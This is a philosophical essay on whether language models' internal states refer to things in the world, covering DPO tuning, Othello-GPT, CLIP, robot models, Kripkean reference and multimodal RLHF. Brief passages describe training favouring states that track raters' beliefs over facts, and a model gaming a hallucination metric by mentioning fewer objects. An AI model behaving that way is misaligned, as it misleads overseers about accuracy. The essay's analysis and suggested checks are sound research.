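The requirement about history comes from biology. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals with hearts survived. Pumping is therefore the heart's function, and a heart is faulty if it stops pumping but not if it is silent. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, show why reference needs something similar. Suppose a neural state in a frog responds to flies and occasionally to bees. If the state referred to whatever triggers it, it would mean "fly or bee" and could never be mistaken. But if the frog has the state because catching flies fed its ancestors, responding to a bee is an error.

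Most people know of enriched uranium only from what others have said or written, yet their thoughts are about uranium. Coelho Mollo and Millière see a language model as one more link in this chain of communication. They add that the form of language often follows the form of the world, as when "Veni, vidi, vici" lists three events in the order they happened. Unlike a text-only model, however, people also have direct contact with many things.

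The third step is the difficult one, because predicting the next token is a task about text. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish this immediate function from further functions that a model may serve by predicting tokens, such as describing things accurately. To show how training could establish one of these, they imagine applying DPO to a model that already follows instructions, using pairs of answers that judges compare only for truthfulness.

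Say the answers are "coconuts float" and "coconuts sink". From the DPO loss given earlier, each training step moves the model's parameters in the direction

$$\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla\ln\pi(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\ln\pi(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

where $y_w$ is the answer the judges preferred, $y_l$ is the other one, and $m$ measures how far training has already shifted the model towards $y_w$. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ makes the step larger when the model still leans the wrong way. Over thousands of pairs, a state that tracks which things float will favour the true answer more reliably than one that tracks how confident a sentence sounds, so training strengthens it. Whether the state succeeds then depends on coconuts as well as on words.

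The model doesn't have to become accurate for this to work. A state in a model that often makes things up can still have the function of tracking the facts, just as a diseased heart still has the function of pumping. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that training for helpfulness and harmlessness may also give a model's states this function, since whether advice helps or harms somebody depends on what happens when they follow it. But they limit the claim about accuracy to areas where the tuning emphasised it. Reference could therefore vary by subject, so that a model's words for cities refer to things in the world but its words for knitting stitches don't.

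### What prediction alone might do

Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that some states refer before any tuning. Their best example is Othello-GPT, a small model that researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without the rules or a picture of the board. Researchers still found directions in its internal vectors that marked each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty". When they changed a square from "yours" to "mine" inside the model, its predictions changed to moves that would be legal on the altered board.

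The model plausibly acquired these states because keeping track of the board helps it predict the next move. Something similar could happen with ordinary text. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so a model that works out the situation needs fewer parameters than one that memorises descriptions. But Othello has fixed pieces and strict rules, unlike most of life, so Coelho Mollo and Millière expect this to happen only in limited areas.

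According to Millière and Buckner, later research suggests that Othello-GPT uses a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local rules that sometimes conflict. This weakens the claim that the model has a coherent picture of the game more than it weakens the claim that a particular state tracks a particular square.

I would worry more about how special the example is.

The moves so far determine an Othello position, so a model's internal state that tracks the board also tracks a pattern in the text. But no amount of text determines whether there is a coconut on the beach this morning.

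A model can also predict text well when the words in it refer to nothing. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, imagines a sophisticated artificial language whose expressions have no connection to anything. A model could learn to predict text in this language and write convincing new passages. But the text would carry no information about a world, so the model would fail Coelho Mollo and Millière's requirements regardless of what prediction selects for. The example therefore doesn't show what prediction selects for when text does carry such information.

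### Why a camera or a body may add nothing

Carrying information is the easy requirement, and photographs meet it at least as well as text does. What matters on this account is why training kept the states that carry it. Coelho Mollo and Millière apply this to several kinds of system:

| System | What the training favours | Does it gain reference? |
|---|---|---|
| Text model tuned for accuracy | Answers that judges consider true | Yes |
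| Othello-GPT | Predicting the next move | Yes, to the board |
| CLIP | Matching pictures with captions | Doubtful |
| Image encoder attached to a frozen language model | Converting picture vectors into a usable form | No, it keeps what the language model had |
| SayCan, a robot directed by a frozen language model | Nothing new in the language model | No, for the same reason |
| RT-2 and OpenVLA, robot models trained on actions | Movements that achieve a goal | Plausibly |

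In SayCan, the language model breaks an instruction into steps that the robot can carry out. The language model doesn't change when the robot picks up a cup or drops it, so the robot's body can't affect what the model's words refer to. RT-2's training does change the states that connect words, images and movements. But such models mostly learn to reproduce recorded movements, so the cup influences them indirectly, mainly because people recorded movements that succeeded in picking it up.

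The verdict on CLIP is hard to reconcile with the one on Othello-GPT. Each model tracks something behind its data because doing so helps with a narrower task. A state that responds to dogs helps CLIP match captions, because dogs in photos lead people to write "dog", and a state that responds to the board helps Othello-GPT predict moves, because the board limits which moves are legal. Edge detectors in the brain likewise evolved because seeing edges helped animals find food and avoid predators. Captions are a much looser guide to a scene than moves are to a board, but that seems a reason to limit CLIP's reference to things that captions reliably mention, such as dogs and beaches, rather than to deny it altogether.

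The frog example offers a better defence of the verdict. A frog that swallows a pellet goes hungry, so its history distinguishes flies from things that look like flies, but nothing in CLIP's training distinguishes a dog from a convincing picture of one. Coelho Mollo and Millière write in their 2026 post that a model with image input still needs the right history to represent more than "patterns in pixel space".

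Coelho Mollo and Millière's conclusion about vision-language models also applies to fewer models than it seems to. They name LLaVA as a model built around a frozen language model, but LLaVA's second training stage adjusted the language model too. They allow that imitating good answers might be enough to give a model's states functions that involve the world, so by their own standard this stage could have given LLaVA's states such functions. Their conclusion doesn't apply to a model like Gemma 4 12B, which learned from text, images and audio together.

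### Can a little tuning make the difference?

Grindrod finds it odd that tuning, a "relatively marginal procedure", could decide whether a model's states are about anything. Before any tuning, GPT-3 wrote impressive text and outperformed earlier models that had been tuned. Pre-training produced most of the performance that led people to ask whether models mean what they write.

Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that performance and reference are separate. Simple animals have states that refer, and a complicated system could produce impressive output without any such states. Tuning may add little to what a model can do and still introduce a standard of correctness that depends on the world.

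The reply answers the objection, but it makes reference harder to establish. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss two models with exactly the same parameters. One was pre-trained and then tuned, while the other reached the same parameters through pre-training alone, by an extraordinary coincidence. The two would give the same answers to every question, but if the reply is right, any state that owes its reference to tuning refers only in the first model. No test of a model's behaviour, or even of its internal workings, could then establish reference without evidence about its history.

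It is difficult to get evidence that a state survived preference tuning because it helped the model tell the truth. Tuning keeps a model close to its starting point, so many of its states would presumably have survived whatever the judges preferred. Quigley and Maynard couldn't supply such evidence for their small simulated agent, or in a second trial of their audit on pre-trained word vectors.

Reference in this sense may also be easy to achieve. Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on Coelho Mollo and Millière's post, points out that engineers tune ordinary industrial controllers until their internal states guide successful behaviour too. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that some controllers have states that refer, since they don't think reference requires a mind. But then chatbots would share reference with some industrial controllers, and showing that a chatbot's words refer would mean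 less than people might have hoped.

### Facts or raters' beliefs?

The direction of each DPO step depends on which answer the judges preferred. Coconuts are not in the formula, so they can influence training only through what the judges believe about them. Cojocariu thinks this undermines the argument. A frog with a bad detector goes hungry whatever anyone believes, but a language model gets a reward when its text agrees with a rater's beliefs, so its training depends on the rater's connection to the world.

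Suppose the raters are right about 95% of the questions they judge. A state that tracks the facts then earns approval 95% of the time, while one that tracks the raters' beliefs always earns it. Training therefore favours tracking the beliefs in the cases where the raters are wrong. If the model can distinguish the facts from the raters' beliefs, selection alone gives no reason to think its states are about the facts.

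How much the reward depends on the world, rather than only on raters' beliefs, depends on how the raters reach their judgments. If a rater drops a coconut into a bucket of water before judging the answers, the coconut determines the reward by way of the rater's belief, which isn't the case if the rater relies on a half-remembered cartoon. Wen and colleagues' experiment with stories, and its correction, showed how much it matters whether the judge has access to what an answer is about. When a program checks the answers, the reward depends even less on beliefs, but such rewards work best for arithmetic and code, where there are no physical objects to refer to.

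Cojocariu also objects that the system being trained is separate from the people who are connected to the world. This seems less important, because shepherds bred sheepdogs by keeping the ones whose work they approved of, and a sheepdog's perception of sheep is still about sheep. Quigley and Maynard likewise count learning from outside rewards, or from a teacher's outputs, as a system's own learning.

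The sheepdog does have sheep in front of it, however, and the frog's detector stops firing when the fly leaves. Cojocariu's strongest point is that a text-only model has no such link to what it writes about. Cojocariu imagines settlers taking one to Mars, where it keeps recommending a step outside for fresh air. The settlers soon use "outside" differently, because going outside can now kill them, but the model's use doesn't change until somebody trains it on what they write.

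The story shows that the model is out of touch, but that isn't quite the same as failing to refer. Someone who comes home after years at sea may still have beliefs about the prime minister, even if they are false. A model with a camera also meets the frog's condition, since its states change when the coconut leaves the picture. Cojocariu denies that a camera is enough, arguing that an organism's connection to the world grows out of a series of encounters that matter to it. This requires much more than contact, and anyone who accepts it will probably conclude that no current model qualifies.

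Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves raise the possibility that models' states have content that doesn't match human concepts. An example would be a state that tracks "whatever raters would accept about coconuts". The world would have shaped this state, and it could be wrong, but it wouldn't quite be about coconuts.

### Is borrowed reference still reference?

Other philosophers think a model's words can refer without special tuning, because the words already referred to things before the model was trained on them. On Saul Kripke's theory of names, "Aristotle" refers to Aristotle because a chain of speakers leads back to the people who named him. A speaker can use the name to refer to him even if they know almost nothing about him or have most of it wrong. Mandelkern and Linzen apply this theory to language models, as Millière and Buckner explain in their survey. If a model counts as part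 of a linguistic community, its words refer to what the community's words refer to.

Kripke also required speakers to intend to use a name as the people they learned it from did, and it is unclear whether a model can intend anything. Koch argues that a model's design takes the place of this intention, because developers build the model to continue existing patterns of use. Pepp drops the requirement and allows that mechanical repetition can pass a name on. Neither answer obviously covers new names. Lederman and Mahowald point out that a model can draw a picture with keyboard characters and name its parts, even though no earlier speaker used those names for those parts.

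Grindrod prefers an account by Gareth Evans, who distinguished the producers of a naming practice from its consumers. Producers can recognise the thing named and add to what the community knows about it. Consumers rely on information from producers, as everyone alive today does with Aristotle, but they still fully count as using the name. Grindrod suggests that language models are only ever consumers. On this view, pre-training matters most for reference and RLHF is optional. The distinction also gives images a role that they lack in Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, because a model that recognised a particular bridge in new photographs and reported a crack in it would be doing some of what producers do.

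Yetman (2025), in *Text as a source of perceptual signal*, compares text to light and sound. People perceive things through light waves and pressure waves because these carry information that people are receptive to. Yetman argues that text also carries enough information and that recent language models are suitably receptive to it. This doesn't imply that the models perceive anything, but Yetman concludes that they don't need images or sound for grounding. Text is often out of date, but this doesn't undermine the comparison, since starlight is out of date too. The more important difference is that a writer chooses what goes into a text.

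Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, accept that models inherit structure from human language but deny that this gives them grounding of their own. They say that models *circumvent* the symbol grounding problem by working with content that people have already grounded. Their formal test compares the set of claims in a model's answer, $P_{\text{AI}}$, with the set that a well-informed person could draw from reliable sources, $P_{\text{human}}$. The answer is sound if

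$$P_{\text{AI}} \subseteq P_{\text{human}}$$

An answer passes if people's sources support what it says. If someone asks what photosynthesis needs, "light and carbon dioxide" passes even though it omits water, while "light, carbon dioxide and soil" fails. A model that repeats a mistake from those sources also passes, so this standard describes borrowing well.

Floridi and colleagues extend the argument to images and robots. They argue that a photograph is more content that people made, and that a robot only processes digital representations of what its sensors detect. Taken at face value, this would also imply that people's words don't refer to things in the world, because a human brain also receives only signals from the eyes and hands. Floridi and colleagues answer that human perception is *experiential*. The disagreement is then largely about whether reference requires experience, and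 Coelho Mollo and Millière designed their theory so that it doesn't.

Rhee's *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) describes nearly the same chain, from the world to people to text to a model's parameters, but accepts the result as a derivative kind of reference. Rhee objects to picturing reference as a hook between one word and one object. We judge whether other people are referring to Paris by a whole pattern of behaviour, such as telling Paris in France from Paris in Texas, explaining how it relates to other things and accepting corrections. Training turns the traces of such patterns in text into numerical relations that the model can use. Rhee agrees with Floridi and colleagues about much of what happens inside a model, so part of their dispute is over what should be called "reference".

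Gubelmann (2024) argues in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need* that the grounding problem arises for natural language only if one assumes a questionable theory of meaning. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025) summarises the position as follows: utterances get their meaning from a community's practices, and the norms of those practices leave traces in the training data that a model can learn. Floridi and colleagues reply that people use models within such practices, but that models don't take part in them. A participant can give reasons and answer for what they say, while a reward changes a model's parameters without being a reason for anything. This is a fair objection to treating RLHF as membership of a community. It is a weaker objection to the claim that the words have meaning, since people can learn train times from a printed timetable, which can't answer for its contents either.

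### When raters can see the picture

Multimodal training and RLHF meet when people judge a model's answer about a picture while looking at the picture themselves. Developers have used this mainly to stop models from describing objects that aren't there. A common measure is the share of invented objects among all those a model mentions:

$$\text{invention rate} = \frac{\text{objects mentioned that aren't in the picture}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}$$

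An early example is *RLHF-V*, by Yu and colleagues (2023). Annotators corrected the faulty parts of a model's description instead of choosing between two descriptions. If the model mentioned an umbrella that wasn't in the image, the annotator deleted the mention and left the rest unchanged. Yu and colleagues then trained the model on each pair of original and corrected descriptions, using a form of DPO that gives extra weight to the changed words. With about 1,400 examples, this lowered the model's hallucination rate by roughly a third. RLHF-V outperformed LLaVA-RLHF, a system from the same period trained on 10,000 ordinary comparisons, which don't identify the faulty words.

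As in text-only tuning, models later took over much of the checking. *RLAIF-V* (2024) splits an answer into separate claims and has an open vision-language model check each one against the picture. This reduced invented objects by about four fifths in a model with 7 billion parameters. However, a checking model may share the biases of the model it checks. If both tend to report an umbrella that isn't in the picture, the error may go uncorrected.

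This kind of tuning supplies what Coelho Mollo and Millière found missing in CLIP. Training favors the corrected description because the picture contains no umbrella, so the picture's content partly determines which states training strengthens. Raters' beliefs are also less likely to replace the facts, because the rater and the model have the same evidence. But that evidence is still a picture, and a computer-generated street would work as well as a real one.

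A model can also lower its invention rate by mentioning fewer objects. A model that mentions ten objects and invents two has a rate of 20%. If it learns to mention only the five most obvious ones, the rate may fall to zero without the model using the picture any better. Researchers can check for this by counting how many of the real objects the model still mentions, and by showing it a picture that does contain an umbrella to see whether it mentions the umbrella.

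Models tend to invent things that usually go with a scene, such as an umbrella on a rainy street, so many corrections concern cases where the language prior and the picture disagree. The corrections are valuable largely because a state gets these cases right by tracking the street in the picture rather than what streets usually contain.
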